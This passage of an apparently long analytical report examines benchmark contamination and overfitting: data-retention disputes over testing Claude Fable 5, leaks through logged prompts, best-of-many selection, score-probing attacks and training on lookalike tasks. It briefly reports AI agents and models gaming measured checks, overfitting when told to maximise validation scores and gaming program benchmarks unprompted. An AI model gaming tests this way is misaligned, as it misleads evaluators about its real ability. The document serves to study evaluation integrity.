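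By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged possible harm, and every access went into a log that they could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because it would not expose its private tasks to the retention rule. The foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld proprietary prompts. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI did test Fable 5, but its safety classifiers blocked some of their questions or passed them to a weaker model.

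Both sides had a reasonable case. ARC Prize planned to reuse its hand-made tasks for about a year, and one leak could have spoiled every later score. Anthropic could reply that its controls were strict and that it didn't train on such data. It might have exempted a well-known tester whose abstract puzzles posed no danger, but an exempt account would have been valuable to anyone who stole its credentials.

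Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5 on July 24 without the 30-day retention rule. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports verified scores dated the same day, including 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The same-day scores suggest that the retention rule, rather than a wider dispute with Anthropic, had kept Fable 5 off the list.

A figure for Fable appeared at about the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that, according to ARC Prize, "Fable-class" models had reached around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. The article does not explain how ARC Prize got the number, which tasks it came from or what retention terms applied. ARC Prize could have used its 25 public games, which would have exposed nothing secret, or made a private arrangement with Anthropic.

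The figure should not count as a verified semi-private score. In early September, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. ARC Prize's list still had none in late November.

### The compromise on stored data

By then, other customers had objected too. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model whose provider kept their data. OpenAI saw a chance to compete and previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19 (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

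Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of that data and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Until the system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

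It is unclear whether this temporary offer covered ARC Prize. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits it to customers' "own internal business applications", and a public leaderboard fits that description poorly, but Anthropic can also authorise individual exceptions. ARC Prize's list eventually included Fable 5, with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, its oldest set of grid puzzles, and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. It also includes Fable 5.2, released in November, with 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize bases its verified scores on semi-private tasks, so it presumably found acceptable terms, though the list doesn't include them.

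The new systems store prompts in the evaluator's own cloud account, where the developer's employees cannot browse them. But the model and the developer's monitoring software still have to process each puzzle, and the evaluator has to trust that neither makes another copy.

An evaluator with a hidden generator would have risked less than ARC Prize by testing Fable 5 in June. It could have accepted the 30-day log and never used the logged puzzles again, whereas ARC Prize would have risked the test itself. The evaluator would still have risked revealing its task families, which might have been reason enough to refuse.

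### Evidence of leaks through ordinary use

In the best-known count of test data that researchers sent to a developer, *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared how each team had used the models with OpenAI's data policy, which treated ChatGPT website conversations differently from API requests. They estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in ChatGPT's first year.

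That figure measures what OpenAI could have used for training. It does not show that OpenAI trained on the samples or that any score rose as a result. Many of the benchmarks were also public, so a later model could have learned them from the web.

More recent work measures how valuable such prompts can be. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Developers whose models take part can receive these questions through their APIs. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. They then trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% with none of this data to 49.9% with the largest share.

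This experiment is the closest evidence of the risk to a hidden generator, because the gain came from training on the same kind of question. But Arena questions come from the public, and the site shares some of its data with developers, so training on them doesn't break secrecy. The experiment shows what a developer could gain from logged prompts, but not that any developer has trained on the logs of a private test.

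No public case appears to show a developer using hidden test tasks sent through its API. ARC Prize acknowledges the possibility of "limited leakage over time" from its semi-private set but reports no confirmed instance. A developer that used the tasks would break a promise to the business customers who provide much of its income, which is a strong reason not to try. Still, the lack of a known case is weak evidence, since an outsider would struggle to detect one. Even a sudden jump in a score would not prove a leak, because practice on similar tasks could produce the same jump.

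### Can a private test make contamination impossible?

Some supporters of private tests make the much stronger claim that contamination is "impossible by design", because developers cannot train a model on a test they have never had access to. This claim appears in the description of a discussion event at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The proposed benchmarks would stay unpublished, run under controlled conditions and change continuously.

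For exact copies, the argument works until the first API run. After that, the developer's servers have received the problems, and only its promises and internal controls keep them out of the next model's training data. Evaluators can avoid this by running the model on a machine they control, if the developer allows it. ARC Prize does so with its fully private set, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the competition, calls "theoretically free from leakage". The qualifier "theoretically" is sensible because people still have access to the tasks.

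Continually changing the puzzles supports the claim better, because a puzzle newly drawn from a large enough range is almost certainly new to the model. A log made during the test cannot help the model being tested, because that model has already been trained. The log can help only a later model, which will get different puzzles.

The model may still have practised on similar puzzles from public generators. After the first request, a developer that keeps the prompt also knows that the test includes seating puzzles.

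## Can repeated scores wear out a test whose questions stay hidden?

Even if an evaluator ran every model on the evaluator's own machines, so that no problem reached a developer's servers, the developer would still learn each model's score. With enough scores from the same problems, the developer could fit later models to those problems without reading any of them.

### What a score gives away

A score on 120 tasks can take 121 values, so it carries at most about 6.9 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 121). One score reveals very little about the hidden tasks, but many scores together can reveal more. The hidden test for ARC-AGI-1 had only 100 tasks, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a technical report on the competition, estimates that participants had received about 10,000 scores on them. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the successor test, participants can infer traits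 of the hidden tasks by watching how the score moves when they change their programs. For example, if a participant adds a routine for counting coloured squares and the program then solves four more tasks, the test probably contains counting tasks.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed with a simple attack that scores can help even someone who cannot solve the problems at all. Suppose a test has 120 yes-or-no questions and a participant submits 40 sets of random answers. Nearly half of the sets will get more than 60 right. The participant keeps those and, for each question, takes the majority answer among them. Each kept set is slightly better than chance on this test, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final set should get about 76 right on this test, but it would get only about 60 right on new questions.

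Hiding the questions doesn't stop this attack, because a participant can submit a program that answers at random but always gives the same answer to the same question.

### The best of twenty versions

AI developers have no reason to submit random guessers, but they often choose between several versions of a model before a release. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each of which would solve 50% of all the tasks the evaluator might have written. They all take the same 120-task test. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from the true accuracy, is

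√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

If the versions' errors are independent, the best of 20 scores will be too high by an average of 1.87 standard errors, or about 8.5 points. The developer releases the top-scoring version and reports 58.5%, although that version is no better than the other 19. The expected excess would be 2.6 points with two versions and 11.4 with a hundred.

In practice the errors are not independent, because the versions face the same tasks and share most of their training. If the test happens to contain many tasks that suit this kind of model, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't help any version win. Only the luck that differs between versions affects the choice. If ρ is the correlation between two versions' scores, the winner's expected lead over the group average is

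1.87 × 4.6 × √(1 − ρ)

At 50% accuracy, ρ equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of tasks that two versions either both solve or both fail.

| Tasks on which two versions agree | Correlation ρ | Expected luck in the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 8.5 points |
| 75% | 0.5 | 6.0 points |
| 90% | 0.8 | 3.8 points |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2.7 points |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar to one another and that this similarity makes a test set last longer under repeated use.

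Picking the top scorer also tends to pick a more accurate version when the versions differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies varied as much as independent luck makes their scores vary, the winner would score about 12 points above the group average, and half of that lead would come from higher true accuracy.

### What new instances change

An evaluator with a generator can retest the winning version, which scored 58.5%, on puzzles made from a new seed. It should then score about 50%, because its luck applied only to the old puzzles.

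The new run has to come after the developer has chosen a version. If the evaluator instead gives each of the 20 versions its own new puzzles and publishes the best result, the versions' errors become independent and the expected luck in the winning score returns to the full 8.5 points. This inflates the score more than a fixed test would.

A generator also makes longer tests possible. With 12,000 puzzles instead of 120, the best of 20 scores would be less than one point too high, though running the models would cost a hundred times as much.

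New seeds cannot remove an advantage that comes from the task families. Suppose a generator has ten equally common families, and 20 versions are equally good at reasoning in general but have different strengths. If each version's skill varies from family to family with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average over the ten families has a standard deviation of 10/√10, or about 3.2 points. The best of the 20 would score about 5.9 points above the group's average. With 100 families, that lead would be about 1.9 points. The lead reflects real skill at the families tested, so it appears with every seed, but it would disappear on different families.

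Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, observed similar selection in computer programs. AI models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips, and the system kept a new version only if it scored better on a set of measured configurations. Of 53 final programs that clearly improved on those configurations, 16 failed to carry the gain over to one that Gallego had held back. (Two of the 16 failed only because the held-back configuration left no room for improvement.)

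In one case, the parameter d was 2 in every measured configuration. The winning program ran about eight times as fast as the original when d was 2, but slower than the original when d was 3. Fresh data with d equal to 2 would not have exposed the problem, just as a new seed doesn't expose a model that is good only at a generator's task families. The models in this experiment received detailed measurements for every configuration, which created stronger pressure than a single published score would, but nobody had asked them to game the test.

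### Ways to limit what scores reveal

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, a set of rules for publishing scores that hides small improvements. With a margin of five points, it works like this:

1. The evaluator scores a new submission in private and compares it with the best score published so far.
2. If the new score is higher by more than five points, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to the nearest five.
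3. Otherwise, the evaluator publishes the old best score again.

Suppose a developer's first four submissions solve 61, 64, 68 and 71 of 120 tasks, or 50.8%, 53.3%, 56.7% and 59.2%, but the developer sees only 50%, 50%, 55% and 55%. It cannot tell whether the second and fourth versions were improvements, so the scores give it little guidance for the next version.

On an ordinary leaderboard, the random-answer attack can inflate a score in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of tasks, so a hundred times as many submissions can multiply the inflation by ten. Under the Ladder, the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n, so extra submissions add very little. The Ladder also seems to have few drawbacks in ordinary use. When Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions,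 with a version that sets its own margin, the rankings hardly changed.

The Ladder does not remove the luck in the best of 20 scores. Blum and Hardt proved that some error of this kind remains under any scoring method, even if the developer chooses all its versions in advance. The Ladder's guarantees are also weak for small tests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) used a stricter Ladder that reveals only whether a submission beat the previous best. For up to 50 submissions and seven improvements on 5,000 examples, the score was guaranteed to be within 4.7 points of the true value. For 120 tasks, the same formula gives a margin of about 30 points.

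Developers can also weaken the Ladder by entering under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An evaluator should therefore count all of a company's variants as coming from one participant.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout, a method for developers who have their own data from the same source as the hidden test. The evaluator compares a model's score on the developer's data with its score on the hidden test. If the two are within a threshold of, say, four points, the evaluator returns the score the developer already knew, so the developer learns only that the scores are close. If the gap is larger, the evaluator returns the hidden score with random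 noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold, so that a developer cannot work out the hidden score by testing models whose gap is near the threshold.

Dwork and colleagues tried this on artificial data with random labels, which no method could predict with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst who used an ordinary hidden set to help choose 500 of 10,000 variables reported an accuracy of over 63%. With the reusable holdout, the overfitting disappeared. But to use it, an evaluator with a hidden generator would have to hand out practice problems from the same distribution as the test, which would reveal the families the evaluator wants to protect.

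Rounding scores is simpler but protects the test less. Rounding a 120-task score to the nearest ten points leaves 11 possible values and halves the information each score can carry, so 20 rounded scores can still reveal as much as ten exact ones. Rounding this coarsely also hides real progress. Rounding to whole percentages conceals almost nothing, because each task is worth 0.8 points.

Limiting attempts works better. In the example with independent errors, testing five versions instead of 20 reduces the expected luck from 8.5 points to 5.3, and testing only one reduces it to zero. The ARC Prize Foundation refuses to let developers use its tests as a development tool. Competitions need to give more frequent feedback, so many keep a second hidden set for final scoring. *ARC Prize 2025* used 120 semi-private tasks for scores during the contest and another 120 private tasks for the final result.

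### Why older tests held up

Researchers reused some famous tests for years without most of these protections, and the damage was smaller than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3–15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 and 11–14 points lower on the new ImageNet.

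Recht and colleagues concluded that scores probably dropped because the new images were slightly harder, rather than because of overfitting. The models' ranking barely changed, and each point that a model had gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later models' advantage should have shrunk on the new ones.

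Kaggle contests provide a broader check because they usually rank participants on one hidden set during the competition and on another at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings across 120 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rules.

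Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested the effect of selection directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 small models and chose the best of each group of 30 either by its test score or by its score on separate data. On CIFAR-10, both methods gave the same test score in 48% of cases, nearly always because they had picked the same model. In 20 of the 24 comparisons in the main results, selecting on the test inflated scores by less, on average, than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when every competitor selected on the test, but a competitor who did so had an advantage over one who did not.

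AI agents that do machine-learning research also seem to overfit little under normal instructions. The agents that Bertran and colleagues studied did as well with the stricter Ladder's yes-or-no feedback as with full scores. They did overfit when given access to the validation data and told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their result on that data was more than 10% better than on data they had never used. A developer facing a hidden test lacks this access but may have a similarly strong incentive to maximise its score.

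This evidence only partly applies to today's AI developers, mainly because the older studies used much larger tests. The score of the best of 20 independent versions would be too high by less than one point on 10,000 test images, but by 8.5 points on 120 tasks. The older studies are therefore more reassuring about rankings on large tests than about a lead of a few points on a small one.

Modern leaderboards also report more than one score. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that when a test scores several kinds of task separately, a model can be "best" in many ways, so the test releases new information more often. They prove that the number of test examples needed to guarantee accurate results can grow exponentially with the number of separate scores.

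Allouah and Duchi also attacked four collections of language-model tests with random rules for choosing which of two models would answer each question, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-back ones in 49% of trials. This happened in 95% of trials when the leaderboard revealed task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. The attacks took 2,048 submissions on one collection and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than a developer would normally make, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, an evaluator with a hidden generator has good reason to publish only an overall score, because separate scores for each task family would also help developers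 work out what the families are.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The older results are also less reassuring when some developers get more attempts than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues made this their main complaint about Chatbot Arena, a site that turns visitors' votes into chess-style ratings. Developers could test unreleased versions of their models privately and publish a rating only for the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta tested another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43.

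In their simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected rating by about 50 points, enough to win about 57% of votes against an average version. In their small test on the real site, two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

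The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings and that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. They estimated that the real benefit was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrank to zero as new votes arrived. They also said that a policy published in March 2024 let any developer test as many versions as the site had room for, and that helping developers find their best model was good.

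Arena was right that a 17-point difference between identical copies is ordinary noise, but a developer exploits that noise by publishing only its best result. The copies' margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these were the usual 95% intervals, the best of 20 identical copies would score about 20 points above their average by luck alone. The simulated 50 points would then also include real differences in quality between versions.

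Willison objected that the operators' first replies ignored the central issue, which was that companies could test dozens of versions and quietly withdraw all but the best. Under their later rules, the operators, by then called LMArena (2025), still let developers test several versions, but they mark a newly released model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

New votes remove luck from a score, as new puzzles from a generator do, but they still reflect the tastes of Arena's visitors. If a developer picks one of 27 versions because voters like its style, that version will probably keep pleasing them after release, whether or not it is better at anything else.

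Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the score of every version tested and limiting how many private versions each developer can test at a time, for example to three. An evaluator with a hidden generator could adopt both rules without revealing any puzzles. Readers would then know whether a winning score was the best of two scores or of 27.

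## Can a developer work out what a hidden generator produces?

A developer can prepare a model for a hidden generator without a leak. Evaluators usually publish sample problems, papers and answer formats, which the developer can use to work out what kinds of problem to train the model on. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened to its first two tests, though it cannot tell whether any developer did it on purpose or how much it raised scores.

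### What outsiders can learn

Sample problems usually reveal the most about a hidden generator. The seating puzzle made with seed 1 contains three of the generator's four kinds of clue, and the one made with seed 2 adds the fourth. Neither contains a redundant clue, so a careful reader might also guess that the generator removes them. But the two puzzles don't show whether the test includes rows of twelve seats, or whether most of its problems are about something other than seating.

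A developer may be able to work out what a hidden generator produces from the evaluator's own paper. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its test of small games, is close to a specification. Each game has at least six levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games use ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and things that act with intent, but no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects.

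The paper also includes a novelty test. Two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is no more than half as long as separate programs for each combined. A developer could give all of this to programmers or AI agents as instructions for making similar games.

The answer format further narrows what the generator could be producing. If every answer is a single whole number, the developer knows that a short program can check it, as reinforcement learning requires. If the developer keeps the prompts sent through its API, they are better evidence than any description.

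Designers also reuse ideas. The *Witness* games take their form from *The Witness*, a 2016 video game in which the player draws paths across a grid, and they run on software from ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of ARC-AGI-1, so generators written for ARC-AGI-1's public tasks could provide practice for ARC-AGI-2.

### How many families a sample exposes

Suppose a generator has K equally common task families and a developer has seen n instances drawn at random. The chance that a particular family has not yet appeared is (1 − 1/K)^n, so the expected number of families seen is

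K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)^n)

With 40 families and 100 instances, this is 40 × (1 − 0.975^100), or about 37. The table compares this generator with one that has ten times as many families.

| Instances seen | Families seen, out of 40 | Families seen, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 24 |
| 50 | 29 | 47 |
| 100 | 37 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 367 |

A developer that logged a single test of 1,000 problems would see all 40 families, and changing the seed afterwards would not hide them again. Adding families helps much more, since a developer with 100 instances from the larger generator would still have missed 78% of what it produces.

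Most generators produce some families of problems more often than others. Suppose ten common families account for 90% of the problems and 30 rare ones for the remaining 10%. A developer who sees 100 instances will have seen about 18 or 19 of the 40 families, but those families produce about 93% of the test. Rare families are easier to keep secret, but they have little effect on the score.

The developer can estimate how much it has missed without knowing how many families exist. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

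share of the distribution still unseen ≈ families seen exactly once / instances seen

In the uneven example, about seven families would appear exactly once among the 100 instances, which gives an unseen share of 7%. The method works because a family that has appeared only once could easily not have appeared at all, so having many such families suggests that many others have not appeared yet.

The result depends on what the developer counts as a family. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, every ARC task follows a different underlying logic. If the developer treats each logic as a separate family, every public task is the only member of its family, and the developer would estimate that all of the hidden tasks use unseen rules. If the developer instead groups tasks by broad ideas, such as symmetry or counting, the same ideas keep recurring, and few seem to be missing from the public tasks.

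Training on the exact rule is more useful than training on broad ideas. A hidden generator is more exposed to such training than ARC is, because all the problems in a family share one template. A developer who identifies the template can train a model on problems almost identical to those in the test.

The calculation also holds only if the samples come from the same distribution as the test. An evaluator can ensure they don't by publishing examples only from families that the test doesn't use, much as ARC Prize deliberately made its private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones.

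### From samples to training data

The paper on ARC-AGI-3 describes a simple way to use public tasks to prepare a model for hidden ones. A model proposes new tasks of the same kind and solves them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process with the improved model. This can produce millions of tasks. With enough of them, nearly every hidden task will resemble one the model has practised on, leaving it little to work out during the test.

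Nguyen and Trinh (2026) show what the work involves for ARC-AGI-2 in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. To propose task families, they wrote a small programming language for grid rules. A typical rule selects one object by a measured property, changes its shape and draws the result. A search program then combined parts of the language into new rules. BARC, an earlier project, used a language model to write new generators based on existing ones.

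Rules that look different often do the same thing. Nguyen and Trinh ran 89,600 candidate rules on a fixed set of grids and found that about 35,000 behaved the same as another rule, in most cases after allowing for rotations and reflections. They accepted 37,102 as distinct. A developer that only counts its programs can therefore greatly overestimate the variety of its practice tasks.

Each task also needed a single defensible answer. Nguyen and Trinh made six pairs of grids for each task, five as examples and one as the test. They kept the task only if the most similar competing rules failed on at least two of the six pairs. They also rejected tasks that any of 12 shortcut programs could solve. One of these programs copies the answer from an example.

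The finished collection had 12,000 rules and 95,993 tasks. Building it took 56 hours on 14 ordinary processors, and an independent audit took another 26 hours. Even a small company could therefore probably afford to make lookalike tasks.

In the last step, the developer trains the model on successful solutions. Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, on 1,036 of its own solutions that had reached the right answer. They also changed how the model used its limited time and had it write programs to check its answers. Its score on the semi-private tasks rose from 26.8% to 44.0%, but most of the gain came from those two changes rather than the training.

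### Gemini 3 and the colour code

ARC's files store each grid as a table of digits, each standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained the digits but did not mention ARC or the colours. The model's reasoning still matched two digits to the correct colours: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

ARC Prize (2025) took this as strong evidence that ARC data is well represented in the model. It concluded that models were overfitting to its first two tests, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", but said it didn't know how much this helped them.

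The remark shows that Gemini 3 recognised ARC's format from the digits alone, but not that it had seen a hidden task, because the colour code is public. The model could have learned the code from the public tasks, from programs that solve them or from articles about the test. Google may also have trained it on many lookalike tasks, but it could have made the same remark without that training. Calling a 3 "green" also doesn't help much in working out the rule.

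An evaluator could measure how much the familiar format helps a model by giving it the same tasks with letters in place of digits. If its accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, 20 points of its score would depend on the format. If its accuracy did not change, the model might still have practised on similar rules, because changing the symbols does not change the rules.

A secret convention would have been more informative than ARC's public one. Suppose the seating generator always calls the leftmost seat "K7", and the evaluator never publishes this name. If a later model used "K7" for the leftmost seat in a puzzle that did not mention the name, the most likely explanation would be that the generator's puzzles had reached the model's training data. This check, like a comparison of sent and unsent puzzles, would not detect a developer that wrote its own lookalike puzzles.

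### Synthetic practice and the private ARC tasks

ARC Prize's contests provide better evidence of what preparation can achieve, because the final scores come from the fully private set. In 2025, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC won with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, ahead of the runner-up's 16.53%. NVARC produced synthetic puzzles and trained a model of at most 4 billion parameters on 3.26 million samples, including altered copies of the same puzzles. The system also used test-time training, in which it trained briefly on each hidden task's examples before answering.

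A leak is unlikely to explain this score, because the entries ran without internet access and ARC Prize had not sent the private tasks to any developer's API. But it is unclear from the score how much the synthetic puzzles contributed, since NVIDIA also credits test-time training and disciplined engineering. Practice on millions of samples was also a poor substitute for the hidden tasks, since the system still failed on about three-quarters of the test.

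Nguyen and Trinh tested the value of synthetic tasks more directly. They started with a later NVARC model that averaged 29.0% on the semi-private set. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised the average to 31.7%. When they trained on those records and all 95,993 of their synthetic tasks, the model scored 28.6%. No version trained on synthetic tasks beat the one trained only on real tasks. Identical runs typically differed by about two points, so the test could have missed a small benefit but would have detected a large one.

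One likely reason is that the synthetic tasks did not look enough like the real ones, as the table shows.

| | Synthetic tasks | Public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of an input grid | 750 cells | 361 cells |
| Output has the same shape as the input | 10.2% of pairs | 69.8% of pairs |

Another possible reason is that the NVARC model had already trained on millions of samples and had little to gain from 96,000 more tasks. Nguyen and Trinh could measure the mismatch because ARC publishes examples. If an evaluator published none, a developer could spend months on practice tasks of the wrong size and shape without finding out.

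With enough preparation, a very small model can score well on ARC without broad ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, and training and answering took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The model cannot hold a conversation or write an essay, so a high ARC score alone is weak evidence of general ability. It solved only about 17% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

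Developers can use an evaluator's descriptions without training a model. ARC Prize has published the basic concepts that its tasks rely on, such as objects and simple geometry. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger wrote programs by hand to detect patterns of this kind and used them to guide a search for each task's rule. Their system, which has no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. That is close to the third-place score in the 2025 contest, although the contest used private tasks.

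On December 4, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen's entry in the 2026 contest, Fields Model, had scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Chen developed it with the AI researcher Simon Frieder, using open-source AI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, and attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation.

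The entries again ran offline, so a leak through an API is an unlikely explanation. Distinguishing preparation from general ability is much harder. Faisal does not describe the tasks used to train Fields Model, and even a team that made no practice tasks would be using open models that may already have been trained on ARC tasks.

Nguyen and Trinh's results suggest that better open models explain much of the rise. All their systems ran within the contest's limits of four graphics chips and 12 hours. Their improved version of the small NVARC model averaged 33.1% on the semi-private tasks. Qwen3.8-27B reached 44.0%, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, reached 56.7% with a tool that checked its programs. An ARC score cannot show whether the larger models reason better in general or saw more ARC-style tasks in training.

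Chen and Frieder also came second in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, 1.4 points behind the winning score of 72.56%. This suggests their approach was not limited to static grid puzzles. But ARC-AGI-3's format and sample games had been public for months, so Chen and Frieder could prepare for that test too.

### What knowing the rules is worth

*Witness* directly measures what a developer could gain by working out a hidden family exactly. In each game, hidden rules determine which paths across the grid count. The researchers ran models on eight public games with no help, with general advice on how to experiment and a list of what each control does, and with the same list and the actual rules. The scores cover the first five levels of each game and reward solving them in few moves.

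| Model | No help | General advice | Actual rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after practice on similar games | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

General advice raised Opus 5's score by less than four points, while the actual rules raised it by another 34. Keeping the rules secret therefore protects most of what this test measures, at least for strong models. The experiment probably overstates what a developer could achieve, because the models could read the correct rules in the prompt, whereas a developer would have to guess the rules and train the model on them.

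The practised version of Qwen had trained on 22 public games whose rules differed from those in the test. It scored about eight points more than the original model with no help, and its lead grew to almost 38 points when it was given the rules. Practice seems to have improved its ability to apply rules more than its ability to discover them.

After this kind of training, the model's score on the 17 private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and the average number of levels it solved per game rose from 0.8 to 1.4. The researchers also tested the model on new layouts of four games whose rules it had practised. Ten rounds of training raised its average on these from about 2.0 levels to 4.0. Practising the right rules therefore added about three times as many levels as practising similar games, though the comparison is rough because the games differ in difficulty.

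The model also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four other tests, which included deciphering invented codes and discovering physical laws. Practice on one kind of puzzle can therefore improve general ability as well as performance on that kind of puzzle.

At the other extreme, preparation can help with just one game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested with a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A hidden family would expose this sort of preparation immediately.

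### Claude Opus 5 on two private tests

Claude Opus 5's result is the hardest to interpret. The model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, at least 22 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder pointed out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles without using the hidden ones, but the company had not explained the gain.

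Guanghan Ning, who leads the Witness project, tested Opus 5 on his own private games. It scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data specific to the genre, though he could not tell from his test what data Anthropic had used.

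Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that these results did not rule out a broad improvement in reasoning. A model's result on a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not show much about how it handles new ones, and a poor result on one unusual game could be an exception. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Kamradt wanted detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks before anyone judged how broad the gain was.

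Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones than on ARC-AGI-3. He expected interactive reasoning to develop as coding had. Developers first mastered a few well-known coding tests, and their models later became useful for a much wider range of programming work.

Kamradt was right that two games are too few to support Ning's first reading. The smaller gain across all the Witness games is better evidence, but its size depends heavily on the harness. The *Witness* paper, published in September, compares the two models on the 17 private games under several conditions. (Its main score for Opus 5 is lower than Ning's July figure, so the games or the harness had probably changed.)

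| What the model worked with | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
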